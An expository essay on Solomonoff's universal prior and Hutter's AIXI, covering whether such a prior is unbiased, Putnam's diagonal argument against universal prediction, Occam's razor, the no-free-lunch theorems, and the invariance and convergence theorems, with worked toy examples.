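# Can a universal prior be unbiased, and can an agent be optimal in every environment?

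## Predicting with a prior over all programs: the basic ideas

A universal prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any data arrive. It gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and more to those with shorter programs. Ray Solomonoff developed the idea in the early 1960s as a general theory of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction. Marcus Hutter later used it to define an idealised agent that acts as well as predicts. Supporters regard the theory as a solution, or something close to one, to the problem of how past experience can justify beliefs about the future. Critics reply that the prior is hardly neutral, because program length depends on the choice of programming language.

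If a source emits ten zeros, nearly everyone would bet on an eleventh, but it is not obvious what justifies the bet. A fair coin is as likely to produce ten zeros followed by a one as it is to produce eleven zeros, with a probability of 1 in 2,048 for each. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) discusses a string of one hundred ones. Coin flips would produce it with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, the same as any other string of that length, yet a simple mechanical process seems a far likelier explanation. The paper adds that Laplace noticed this around 1800 but lacked the mathematics to quantify it.

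Solomonoff answers this by comparing the lengths of programs. A program that prints zeros forever is very short. A program that prints ten zeros and then a one must encode the number ten, so it is usually a bit longer. If shorter programs count for more, another zero is the better prediction. This doesn't yet explain why shorter programs should count for more, or which programming language to use when measuring their length.

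### Priors, and the trouble with equal weights

The theory is Bayesian. A Bayesian starts with a set of hypotheses and a prior, which is the probability of each hypothesis before any data. Each hypothesis h assigns a probability h(x) to any possible data x. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales:

probability of h after seeing x = w(h) · h(x) / ξ(x), where ξ(x) = Σ w(g) · g(x).

Here w is the prior and the sum runs over every hypothesis g. The quantity ξ(x) is called a mixture because it is a weighted average of the probabilities that all the hypotheses assign to the data x. We can use it to predict without choosing a single hypothesis. The probability that a 1 follows x is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added to the end.

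None of this determines the prior. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011), a long defence of Solomonoff's theory, explains why weighting all hypotheses equally fails. Programs can express infinitely many hypotheses, and equal weights over an infinite list would all have to be zero. Equal weighting also gives different answers depending on which possibilities are weighted equally. If every string of eleven bits has the same probability, the chance of another zero after ten zeros is still 1/2, so the forecaster never learns anything. If instead every possible proportion of zeros in the source has the same probability, as Laplace assumed, the chance is 11/12.

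### From Turing machines to Solomonoff's prior

A Turing machine, introduced by Alan Turing in 1936, is a minimal model of computation. It consists of a finite table of rules and a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. According to the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can compute anything that a person could work out by a fixed procedure. A universal Turing machine takes a description of any other Turing machine, followed by an input for that machine, and produces the same output that machine would. There are infinitely many universal machines because there are infinitely many ways to encode the descriptions. The one a theorist uses to measure program lengths is called the reference machine, and choosing it amounts to choosing a programming language.

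On a reference machine U, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

Rathmanner and Hutter contrast a thousand 9s, which a one-line loop can print, with a thousand random digits, which no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print. The length of the shortest program that prints a string is called its Kolmogorov complexity, after Andrey Kolmogorov, who published the measure in 1965, though Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, counts Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin as three independent founders of the field.

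Predicting a growing sequence calls for a slightly different device, a monotone machine. Its input tape and its output tape both run one way only. It can never take back a bit that it has printed, so further input can only lengthen the output. Now let a fair coin decide every input bit. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Since a given program of n bits turns up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, this comes to

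M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), over all minimal programs p whose output on U begins with x.

A program is minimal if removing bits from its end would stop it from producing the output. Without that condition, the sum would count the same program many times, each time with different unnecessary bits at the end.

The coin flips also give a reason to favour short programs. All 20-bit inputs are equally likely. If a program is 5 bits long and the machine ignores whatever follows, then 2¹⁵ = 32,768 of those inputs begin with it, while only 32 begin with any particular 15-bit program. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a justification of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simpler explanations, because the preference for simplicity follows from treating all long inputs alike. However, which programs count as short depends on the machine U.

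### A machine with four programs

Universal machines are too complicated to work through by hand, but a toy monotone machine can show the steps. Its first few input bits select one of four behaviours.

| Input begins with | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000… without end | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0101… without end | 1/4 |
| 110 | a single 0, then nothing more | 1/8 |
| 111 | a copy of the input bits that follow | 1/8 |

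The program 0 produces the string 00 and contributes 1/2. The copying program also produces it if the next two coin flips are zeros, so the input 11100 adds 1/32. The other two programs never print 00, so M(00) = 1/2 + 1/32 = 17/32. For the string 01, the alternating program contributes 1/4 and the input 11101 contributes 1/32, so M(01) = 9/32.

Now suppose the first bit is a 0. All four behaviours are compatible with it, but the copying program had only an even chance of printing it, so M(0) = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 15/16. Bayes' rule turns the weights into 8/15 for endless zeros, 4/15 for alternation, 2/15 for the program that stops and 1/15 for copying. The probability that the next bit is a 0 is M(00)/M(0) = 17/30, and the probability that it is a 1 is 9/30.

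Those two numbers do not add up to one. The missing 4/30 is the probability that the machine has run the program 110 and will never print anything again. In a semimeasure such as this one, the probabilities of x0 and x1 may sum to less than the probability of x. In *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, partly presented at a workshop in 1984, Solomonoff (2013) corrects for this by dividing each probability by the sum of the two, so the probability that the next bit is 1 becomes M(x1)/(M(x0) + M(x1)). On the toy machine, the same correction gives a probability of 17/26, about 65%, for another 0.

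After ten zeros, the only behaviours that still fit are printing zeros forever, with weight 1/2, and copying, with weight 2⁻¹³. The chance that the next bit is a 1 has dropped to 1 in 8,194.

### The same prior as a mixture

The table already contains the other way to define the prior. Each row is a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to strings, and M is the average of the four with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A universal machine does the same with an infinite table, in which every monotone machine T has a codeword. The resulting mixture is

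M(x) = Σ w(T) · ν_T(x), with w(T) = 2^(−length of T's codeword),

where ν_T(x) is the probability that T prints something beginning with x when it reads coin flips. No codeword is the beginning of another, and this keeps the total weight at or below one.

The hypotheses in this sum are the lower semicomputable semimeasures. "Lower semicomputable" means that a program can generate better and better estimates of the probability from below, with no guarantee at any moment of how close they are. The hypotheses can leak probability because the theory admits all machines, including those that stop printing, since no program can list exactly the machines that print forever. Admitting them all makes the mixture itself a member of the class it averages over. The mixture is not computable, because finding the exact value of M(x) would require knowing which programs eventually print x, and no general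 procedure can determine that.

Solomonoff did not have all of this at the start. Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, dates the invention to 1960. In the abstract of *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), Solomonoff proposes four models of prediction and concedes that there are few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, supplied the rigour, partly in a 1971 dissertation published in English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010).

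Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that the coin-flip definition and the mixture definition give exactly the same set of priors. For decades, textbooks had treated the two definitions as interchangeable based on the weaker fact that each prior of one kind stays within a constant factor of each prior of the other. One half of the proof is the regrouping by codewords above. The other half takes any lower semicomputable list of positive weights with a total of at most one and constructs a universal machine whose codewords reproduce those weights. Choosing the machine therefore determines the weights, and a machine exists for practically any weights that someone might want.

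What all these priors share is dominance. A mixture never assigns data less than a fixed fraction of the probability that any one of its components assigns:

M(x) ≥ c · ν(x) for every string x, with a constant c > 0 that depends on ν but not on x.

The constant is the weight of ν in the mixture. If a hypothesis has a ten-bit codeword, M assigns the data at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the hypothesis does, however long the data grow. Wood and colleagues point out that the proofs of successful prediction require only dominance, and that some semimeasures that are not Solomonoff priors also have this property.

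Rathmanner and Hutter report that, for a genuinely universal machine, the probability of a break in the pattern after n identical bits is about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. This probability shrinks unevenly as n grows. A break is more likely after 1,000,000 identical bits than after 982,093, because a million is a simpler number, so the program for "a million zeros, then a one" is shorter. The formula is nearly useless for n = 10, because the constant factor depends on the machine, and the theory assigns no particular probability to an eleventh zero until someone fixes the machine.

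### Three meanings of "unbiased"

Whether such a prior is unbiased depends on what "unbiased" means, and people in this debate have used the word in at least three senses.

The oldest idea of neutrality is to treat all hypotheses equally, and Solomonoff's prior does not do this. The toy machine gives endless zeros four times the weight of copying. If every row had a weight of 1/4 instead, the toy prediction after a single zero would be a tie between 0 and 1. The prior does treat input strings of the same length equally, and Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, make that indifference one of four principles from which they derive the theory. Their own example shows that the resulting probabilities still depend on how the objects are encoded. A closed box holds a carrot, an apple or an orange. A binary code that first separates vegetables from fruit gives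 the carrot a probability of 1/2 and each fruit 1/4, while a code with one letter per object gives each of them 1/3. Sterkenburg adds that replacing the fair coin with a biased one leads to the same family of priors, as long as the machines change to match. It is therefore hard to see how the coin's fairness could be the source of any neutrality.

Independence of the language is a different demand. If we swap the first two codewords of the toy machine, so that 0 selects alternation and 10 selects endless zeros, the hypotheses and the fair coin stay the same, but the prediction after one zero flips, and a 1 now has probability 17/26. After ten zeros the two machines almost agree, since the recoded one gives the next symbol a 1 in 4,098 chance of being a 1. Solomonoff raised the issue in the 1964 abstract, and two decades later he held that the prior clearly depends on the machine but that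 a large amount of data makes the choice "relatively" unimportant. The usual support for this view is the invariance theorem, which limits how far program lengths on two machines can differ. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the field's working practice as proving only what holds for every universal machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes instead that everyone agree on a single machine as a convention. Sterkenburg notes that two priors can differ by any factor on a given string if one may choose the machines after seeing it.

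A predictor can also be called unbiased if its forecasts end up right no matter what generates the data. Its starting weights may be lopsided, as long as the data eventually correct them. Universal priors do best here because of dominance, but only for sources that a program can describe. Sterkenburg counts that restriction as an assumption about the world, though a very broad one. He also contrasts the theory with what he takes to be the standard Bayesian view, that every prior suits some circumstances and fails in others.

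A prior can be unbiased in one of these senses but not in another. For example, the priors from the two toy machines give different predictions for the second bit, but if zeros keep coming, both assign a probability close to 1 to endless zeros.

A predictor can recover this way because its forecasts do not affect the sequence. The corrective data arrive whether its early forecasts were good or bad. An agent such as Hutter's AIXI, which chooses actions to maximise expected reward under a universal prior, sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. If its prior makes some harmless action look disastrous, the agent may never try it, and then no evidence will ever correct the mistake. The choice of language, whose effect on a predictor fades after a few bits, could therefore permanently determine how an agent acts.

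## From 1963: whether any predictor can do without assumptions

### Carnap's search for a single inductive method

Solomonoff's theory grew partly out of the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted inductive reasoning to have rules as exact as those of deductive logic. The rules would fix a number c(h, e), the degree to which evidence e confirms a hypothesis h. Anyone with the same evidence and the same language would have to arrive at the same number.

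Carnap (1945), in *On Inductive Logic*, started from state-descriptions, each a complete account of a small world that lists which properties every individual thing has. Each state-description gets a positive weight, and the weights sum to one. Then c(h, e) is the weight of the state-descriptions in which both h and e hold, divided by the weight of those in which e holds. Carnap rejected equal weights, although they look like the obvious choice, because they would commit us "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". Equal weights make learning impossible for strings of bits in the same way.

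Carnap's preferred measure, c*, gives equal weight to each possible count of things with the property, then divides each count's weight equally among the state-descriptions with that count. With a single property this reproduces Laplace's rule, which says that if s₁ out of s things have had the property, the next one has it with probability (s₁ + 1)/(s + 2). With more properties the formula becomes (s₁ + w)/(s + k), where k is the number of kinds of thing the language can distinguish and w is the number of those kinds that have the property.

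Suppose the first three birds observed are all black. If "black" is the only predicate in the language, Carnap's c* gives a probability of 4/5 that the next bird is black. Adding the predicate "heavy" creates four kinds of bird, two of them black, and lowers the probability to 5/7, although the evidence is the same. So the dependence on language that critics find in Solomonoff's prior was already present in Carnap's system. Carnap conceded that only the consequences of c*, not its definition, could justify choosing it.

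### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published a reply in 1963. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) presents it as a conflict between two conditions. The first is that a formal method of induction should eventually detect any pattern that a program can generate, meaning that the probability it gives to the correct next symbol should rise above 1/2 and stay there. The second is that the method should be computable, because a rule that nobody could carry out even with unlimited time is hardly a method. Putnam proved that no assignment of probabilities meets both conditions.

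Carnap's c* plainly fails the first. It depends only on counts, so after fifty 0s and fifty 1s in strict alternation it still gives the next symbol a probability of 51/102, or 1/2. A rule that takes account of order would handle this case, but Putnam's proof supplies a recipe for finding a blind spot in any computable predictor:

1. Compute the probability that the predictor gives to a 1 as the first symbol.
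2. If it is above 1/2, write a 0. Otherwise write a 1.
3. Give the predictor the symbols written so far, compute its probability for a 1 as the next symbol, and return to step 2.

The predictor never gives the next symbol in the sequence a probability above 1/2. Yet the sequence is computable, because the predictor's program plus this short recipe prints it.

The recipe produces the sequence 101010… when applied to Laplace's rule. Before any data, the rule assigns probability 1/2 to a 1, so the recipe writes a 1. The rule then assigns probability 2/3 to another 1, so the recipe writes a 0. The probability of a 1 returns to 1/2, which produces a 1, and then rises to 3/5, which produces a 0. The rule assigned the first six symbols probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7.

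Each patch to the rule only changes which sequence it fails to predict. For example, one could put half the prior on endless alternation, starting with a 1, and leave the other half on Laplace's rule. The patched predictor is still computable, so the recipe still applies. The predictor gives an initial 1 the probability 3/4, so the recipe writes a 0, which refutes the alternation hypothesis. The full sequence begins 01101010…, and the predictor again never gives the coming symbol a probability above 1/2.

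Carnap answered that the published systems did not assume that things come in an order. For a future system that did, he wanted to consider only "laws of finite span", in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam's example of a law outside this class was that red occupies the prime-numbered positions. Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously, while Putnam thought existing scientific methods could establish it. Carnap's answer avoids the demand to learn every computable pattern, but only by assuming in advance which patterns matter.

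Putnam believed that ordinary science escapes the problem. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and a simple method is to predict with the earliest one that still fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, the method eventually settles on it. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, replies that the method's success depends on which hypotheses are proposed, so the assumption lies in the list of proposals. No program can list working hypotheses that cover every computable pattern, so the method misses some patterns if a program supplies the list. If the list comes from human creativity, a Bayesian can use the same list and do equally well.

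Putnam also wanted a language rich enough to state scientific hypotheses, so it had to include at least arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that this requirement also conflicts with computability. It examines a 1982 framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir in which every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. If an arithmetical formula could define these probabilities, then "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no arithmetical formula can do that. Every computable function can be defined by an arithmetical formula, so the probabilities are far from computable. The paper then bases the probabilities on what is provable instead of what is true, which makes them definable but still not computable.

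### Levin's way around the argument, and where it fails

Levin's class of hypotheses, the lower semicomputable semimeasures, seems to avoid the problem. Sterkenburg explains why by analogy with functions on whole numbers. No program can list all the computable functions that give an answer for every input. If one could list them as f₁, f₂, f₃…, then the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and give an answer for every input, so it would be on the list. But if g were f₇, for example, then g(7) = f₇(7) + 1 = g(7) + 1, which is impossible.

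If we also allow functions whose programs sometimes run forever, a program can list them all. The contradiction disappears because g may have no value at 7. Universal priors avoid the contradiction in the same way, by allowing programs that stop printing, so a mixture of all the hypotheses in Levin's class can itself belong to the class.

The mixture M is still not computable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, prove this by applying Putnam's recipe to M. If M were computable, the recipe would produce a computable sequence whose first t symbols have a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ under M. This would contradict dominance. For example, if the hypothesis that predicts exactly this sequence has a 300-bit codeword, M can never give the sequence a probability below 2⁻³⁰⁰, but its first 301 symbols would have a probability of at most 2⁻³⁰¹.

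The same recipe causes no contradiction when a program can only approximate M from below. At every step the recipe must determine whether a probability is above 1/2, and rising estimates may never show whether it is.

This looks like a reasonable compromise between Putnam's two conditions, since M learns every computable pattern and a program can approximate it. On a more ambitious reading, the members of Levin's class are rival predictors instead of hypotheses about the world. M's total logarithmic loss never exceeds any rival's by more than a constant. M would then succeed wherever any method can, which is the kind of justification the philosopher Hans Reichenbach had sought for induction.

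A prediction, however, is a ratio of two values of M, M(x1)/M(x). Approximations to the numerator and denominator both rise, so the ratio can move in either direction. Leike and Hutter proved that no program can approximate these ratios from below. Their proof uses an earlier theorem about a sequence of doubled symbols, such as 00 11 11 00…, on which M's probability that the second symbol of a pair will match the first does not converge to 1. If the ratios could be approximated from below, so could a rival predictor that copies M's predictions for the first symbol of each pair and assigns probability 1 to a matching second symbol. Dominance would then limit M's total loss on the second symbols, but on this sequence that loss grows without limit.

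Sterkenburg found a simpler proof, which stays closer to Putnam:

1. Suppose a program can approximate M's predictions from below. Whenever M gives a 1 more than 1/2, the program will eventually discover this.
2. Search for a run of 1s after which M gives another 1 more than 1/2. Such a run exists, because M learns the sequence of endless 1s. Write down the run, followed by a 0.
3. Search for a number of further 1s after which M again gives a 1 more than 1/2. There must be one, because the symbols so far followed by endless 1s also form a computable sequence. Write these 1s, followed by another 0.
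4. Repeat step 3 forever.

The resulting sequence is computable, yet M infinitely often favours a 1 just before a 0 appears. This contradicts the fact that M learns every computable sequence, so the supposition in step 1 is false. Putnam's original construction had to decide at every step whether M favours a 1, but this one only has to confirm it when it is true, which approximation from below can do.

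M's predictions are still limit computable, which means that a program can print a series of guesses that eventually settles near M's prediction, but there is no way to tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter treat limit computability as the minimum requirement for a useful theoretical ideal. Predictions remain limit computable after Solomonoff's correction for missing probability. Discarding all the programs that stop printing would fix the loss more directly, but for some reference machines the resulting probabilities are not even limit computable.

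Sterkenburg shows that we can't escape Putnam's recipe by accepting all limit-computable predictors as methods and looking for the best of them. The recipe defeats these predictors too if it can use an imaginary device that reports which programs halt, and the same happens at every higher level of computability. The problem also arises in practice, because anyone who predicts with M has to stop the calculation at some point and use the current guess. If a program determines when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, so there is a sequence it fails to predict.

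Sterkenburg concludes there can be no universal prediction method. This seems right if a method must be something one could carry out. The conclusion is compatible with the theorem that M, as a mathematical object, learns every computable pattern, but no computable approximation to M can have that guarantee in full.

### What the prior does for Occam's razor

Rathmanner and Hutter's case for Occam's razor rests on the fact that random coin flips favour short programs. The main obstacle is the equivalence between machines and weights that Wood and colleagues proved, which Sterkenburg extended in 2017 and calls a representation theorem:

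{ M_U : U is a universal machine } = { Σ w(ν) · ν : w is an admissible weight function }.

The sum is over Levin's class, and the allowed weights are those from which Wood and colleagues could build a machine. In effect, choosing a machine means choosing how much to believe each hypothesis at the start.

The proof by Wood and colleagues shows how to build a machine that gives hypotheses the weights we choose. Suppose someone wants to give a very intricate hypothesis H a weight of 5/8. Since 5/8 = 1/2 + 1/8, we can reserve the codewords 0 and 100 for H, and start the codewords of all other hypotheses with 101 or 11. The machine is still universal. H now has a one-bit codeword, so it is the simplest hypothesis by this machine's standard, and someone who believes H could cite Occam's razor in its favour.

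The coin can be varied just as freely. If it lands on 1 three times out of four, the four-bit program 1111 has a probability of 81/256, about 0.32, and the one-bit program 0 has a probability of 0.25, so the longer program gets more weight. Since a biased coin leads to the same family of priors as a fair one, a single prior can appear to favor short programs in one description and not in another.

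Sterkenburg adds that the proof that these priors predict well needs only dominance, not simplicity. A prior constructed by Wood and colleagues illustrates this, because it predicts well but is not the Solomonoff prior of any machine. It uses a fair coin for the first bit and a universal prior from the second bit on. It still dominates every hypothesis in the class, so it learns every computable pattern. But it leaks no probability at the first bit, whereas every Solomonoff prior leaks some at every step, because its machine always has programs that stop there.

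A weak form of the razor does hold. The weights sum to at most one, so fewer than a million hypotheses can each have a weight above one in a million. There are infinitely many hypotheses and only finitely many short programs, so nearly all hypotheses with long programs must have tiny weights, whichever machine is used. But this is true of any prior over an infinite list, and it doesn't tell us how to rank two particular hypotheses.

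In *Universal prediction* (2018), Sterkenburg concludes that the suggested justification of Occam's razor fails and questions whether compressibility is a good notion of simplicity. One reason for doubt is that every computable predictor corresponds to some code that gives short descriptions to the strings to which the predictor assigns high probability. The advice to prefer what is simple is therefore empty until someone specifies a code. Rathmanner and Hutter sometimes treat the razor as a premise, writing that if we adopt it and assume a general bias towards structured environments, we can prove that inductive learning works. This is easier to defend than the claim that the mathematics establishes the razor.

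### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s David Wolpert and others proved the no-free-lunch theorems. Roughly, if we average over all possible data sets and count each equally, every learning algorithm performs equally well. An algorithm that does better than another on some data must therefore do worse on other data.

Sequences of three bits are enough to show why. There are eight of them, and a uniform distribution gives each a probability of 1/8. Suppose two rules both guess 0 for the first bit. After that, one guesses that each bit will match the one before it, and the other guesses that it will differ.

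| Sequence | Correct guesses, "repeat" | Correct guesses, "switch" |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 1 |
| 001 | 2 | 2 |
| 010 | 1 | 3 |
| 011 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 2 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 2 | 0 |
| Total out of 24 | 12 | 12 |

Any other rule, including one based on a universal prior, would also score 12. Whatever the bits so far, half of the matching sequences continue with a 0 and half with a 1, so each guess is right half the time.

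Adopting the uniform distribution means being certain that the past holds no information about the future, so it is an assumption, even though it may not look like one. It is the same set of equal weights that Carnap rejected in 1945.

Assuming a uniform distribution also means being almost certain that the data have no pattern. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ programs shorter than 980 bits. So on any reference machine, the chance that a uniformly random 1,000-bit string has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself is less than one in a million.

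Any departure from uniformity favours some rules over others. Suppose that 000 and 111 each have probability 1/4 and the other six sequences each have probability 1/12. The "repeat" rule then averages 1.83 correct guesses out of three, and the "switch" rule averages 1.17. If the extra probability goes to 010 and 101 instead, the two scores swap, so whether a predictor's bias helps or hurts depends on whether it matches the source of the data.

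Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, accept that a learner needs a bias, but deny that it needs a different one for each field. They use the theory of program length to argue for a single universal bias towards simplicity, which would let an algorithm succeed on all problems of interest. Rathmanner and Hutter call the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorems "misguided", since nobody who has seen only black ravens thinks that the next one is equally likely to be any colour. In their view, Solomonoff induction shows that general learning is possible if the environment has some structure, even if we don't specify in advance what kind.

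This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorems make all learning algorithms equally reasonable, but it doesn't show that learning can work without assumptions. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge this difficulty when they discuss the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's assumption that a hypothesis which fits enough training examples will also fit new ones. If we believe this because it has worked so far, our argument is circular, as David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century.

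Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, question the view of learning behind the theorems. The theorems treat an algorithm as taking only data as input, so any bias must be built into the algorithm and needs justification. But many standard algorithms also take a model as input, meaning a set of hypotheses that the user considers worth trying. Such an algorithm can be justified relative to the model, because it will do well if the model contains a good hypothesis. Bayes' rule works this way, and its guarantees hold for the hypotheses that have positive weight.

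On this view, the theorems still allow many proofs that one algorithm is better than another, and whoever chooses the model is responsible for the assumptions. Solomonoff's proposal can be seen as an attempt to make that choice once and for all, by including every hypothesis a program can express.

### Is computability a real assumption?

Colin Howson, a philosopher of probability, argued in *Hume's Problem* (2000) that a Bayesian's assumptions about induction enter through the prior. If the conclusions favour a future that resembles the past, it is because the prior already did. Howson also held that these assumptions must be restrictive, since no prior can cover everything that might be true. Sterkenburg applies this argument to universal priors and adds that choosing any particular level of computability looks arbitrary. The statistician Mark Schervish joked that, as far as anyone knows,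 nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

Hutter and Rathmanner consider computability about the weakest assumption that still allows learning. It covers every physical theory that anyone can simulate, as well as random sources whose probabilities a program can calculate. Levin and Alexander Zvonkin similarly wrote in 1970 that if we know nothing about a sequence, the weakest assertion we can make is that it is random with respect to the universal prior.

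We can test these positions by applying Putnam's recipe to the true values of M, although no program can do this. The result is a definite infinite sequence in which M never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2. M therefore never learns to predict this sequence, so Howson is right that the prior excludes something.

But no computable predictor does much better than M in that world. M gives the first t symbols a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ, and by dominance, for each computable predictor, M's probability is always at least a fixed fraction of that predictor's. If a predictor has a 100-bit codeword, its total advantage over coin flipping on this sequence never exceeds 100 bits, even after a trillion symbols.

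Sterkenburg would answer that the comparison is unfair because M cannot be run either. M is unbeatable only among predictors less powerful than itself. Its predictions are limit computable, so the sequence that defeats them is too, and some limit-computable predictor gets every symbol of that sequence right.

Sterkenburg also asks why anyone who assumes a computable world should choose Levin's class. A mixture over only the computable probability measures would express that assumption more directly, and its probabilities for the next symbol would always sum to one. Solomonoff proposed this mixture as one of his models in 1964. Levin's larger class is mathematically convenient because a program can list its members and approximate their mixture from below. But that convenience gives no reason to think that the world contains sources whose output might stop at any moment.

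Both sides can agree that universal priors assume computability, and that this is a far weaker assumption than most statistical models make. I.i.d. models, for instance, treat the order of the data as irrelevant, which rules out even simple alternation. For prediction, the prior's weights matter more than whether we call this assumption a bias. Two people who both expect a computable world can still disagree about the next symbol if they choose different machines, because the machine determines the weights.

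## 1964 to 1978: what a change of reference machine can and cannot alter

Two universal priors can disagree only to a limited extent, which Sterkenburg finds already indicated in Solomonoff's 1964 proposal. In 1978 Solomonoff added a limit on how far a universal prior can differ from the true probabilities. Both results limit the total difference, and most of the later dispute is about what that leaves open.

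### The invariance theorem

Take two reference machines, U and V, and write K_U and K_V for the complexities they give. Because V is universal, it has a program that reads any program written for U and does whatever U would have done with it. Programmers call such a thing an interpreter or, more loosely, a compiler. Let c be its length in bits. This is the compiler constant, and the invariance theorem states that

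K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c for every string x.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Let p be the shortest program that prints x on U. Its length is K_U(x).
2. Give V the compiler, followed by p.
3. V now does what U would do with p, so it prints x. The combined program has c + K_U(x) bits, and the shortest program for x on V can't be longer than that.

The same compiler works for every program, so c does not depend on x. Exchanging U and V gives a second inequality with its own constant, so the two complexities never differ by more than the larger constant.

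Probabilities obey a similar rule, with a factor in place of the added constant:

M_V(x) ≥ 2^(−c) · M_U(x) for every string x.

The reason is that when V runs on coin flips, the first c flips spell out the compiler with probability 2^(−c). V then treats the remaining flips as U would, so its output begins with x with probability M_U(x). Other inputs that lead to x can only increase the total probability of x. This is another case of dominance, in which U's universal prior is a component of V's.

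The two compiler constants can differ greatly. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that for any string x, however complex on U, some other universal machine gives x a complexity of 1 bit. One such machine prints x if the first input bit is 0, and treats the rest of the input as U would if the first bit is 1. It can run any of U's programs with one extra bit, so no string is more than one bit more complex on it than on U. But a program that simulates this machine on U has to contain x, so if x has a complexity of 5,000 bits on U, the program needs at least 4,999 bits. The theorem guarantees that a constant exists for each pair of machines but sets no upper limit on its size.

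### A hundred bits, spent early or late

Logarithmic loss shows what the constant means for predictions. It charges a predictor −log₂ of the probability it gave to the symbol that actually came. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/1,024 costs ten bits, and certainty in the right symbol costs nothing. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply, so their losses add up, and the total loss on a string x is −log₂ M(x). Taking logarithms of the inequality above gives

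total loss with V ≤ total loss with U + c.

This holds for every finite string, without any assumption about where the string came from.

Suppose the compiler is 100 bits long and the data consist of a million bits. Predicting each bit with probability 1/2 gives a total loss of a million bits. If the prior built on U loses 400,000 bits, the prior built on V loses at most 400,100. The extra loss averages at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per prediction, and this bound shrinks as the data grow.

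Under the same inequality, the probability U assigns to the data can be 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times the probability V assigns. V's entire 100-bit loss relative to U can also come at the start. If U is practically certain of the right symbol every time, V could assign the right symbol a probability of 1/2 a hundred times in a row, 1/1,024 ten times, or 2^(−100) once. The theorem therefore allows someone who uses V for only ten predictions to get all ten wrong at 99.9% confidence.

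The number of such mistakes is limited. Whenever V gives the right symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, it loses at least one bit. If U loses 50 bits on some endless sequence, V can make at most 150 such mistakes on it.

### Solomonoff's convergence bound

The invariance theorem compares two priors with each other. Solomonoff's 1978 result compares a universal prior with the truth. In the form given by Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, it applies whenever a computable source μ generates the bits:

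Σ E[ (M(0 | past) − μ(0 | past))² ] ≤ ½ ln(1/w), with w roughly 2^(−K(μ)).

The sum runs over infinitely many predictions. E is the average over the sequences that μ might produce, and w is the constant in the dominance inequality M(x) ≥ w · μ(x). K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities. Since ln(1/w) is about K(μ) · ln 2, the right-hand side is about 0.35 · K(μ).

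The proof combines two facts. By dominance, M's total loss exceeds that of the true source by at most ln(1/w), if we measure loss with natural logarithms. And if M's probability for a single symbol is off by d, this costs M at least 2d² on average, by a standard inequality of information theory. So twice the sum of the squared errors is at most ln(1/w). (Rathmanner and Hutter's version of the bound is twice as large, because they add up the squared errors for both symbols.)

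If the source has a 1,000-bit program, the expected squared errors over infinitely many predictions add up to at most about 347. An error of 0.1 contributes 0.01 to this sum, so the expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more is at most about 34,700. An infinite sum of squared errors can only be finite if the errors shrink towards zero, so M's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

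*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives an even simpler argument for deterministic sources. If M gives the correct symbol probability p, the shortfall 1 − p is at most −ln p. The shortfalls therefore add up to no more than the total log loss, which by dominance is at most about K(μ) · ln 2. For a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, this bound is about 693.

Switching to another reference machine with a 100-bit compiler raises K(μ) from 1,000 to at most 1,100 bits, and the limit on the sum of squared errors from 347 to at most 381. The limit grows by only 10%, but that allows about 3,500 more predictions that are off by 0.1.

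Hutter also argues that essentially no other prior could have a better bound. For any prior that a short program can compute, the bound is lower by a constant at best, and for most sources a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable. The constant in this argument also depends on the reference machine, so the argument can't determine which machine to use.

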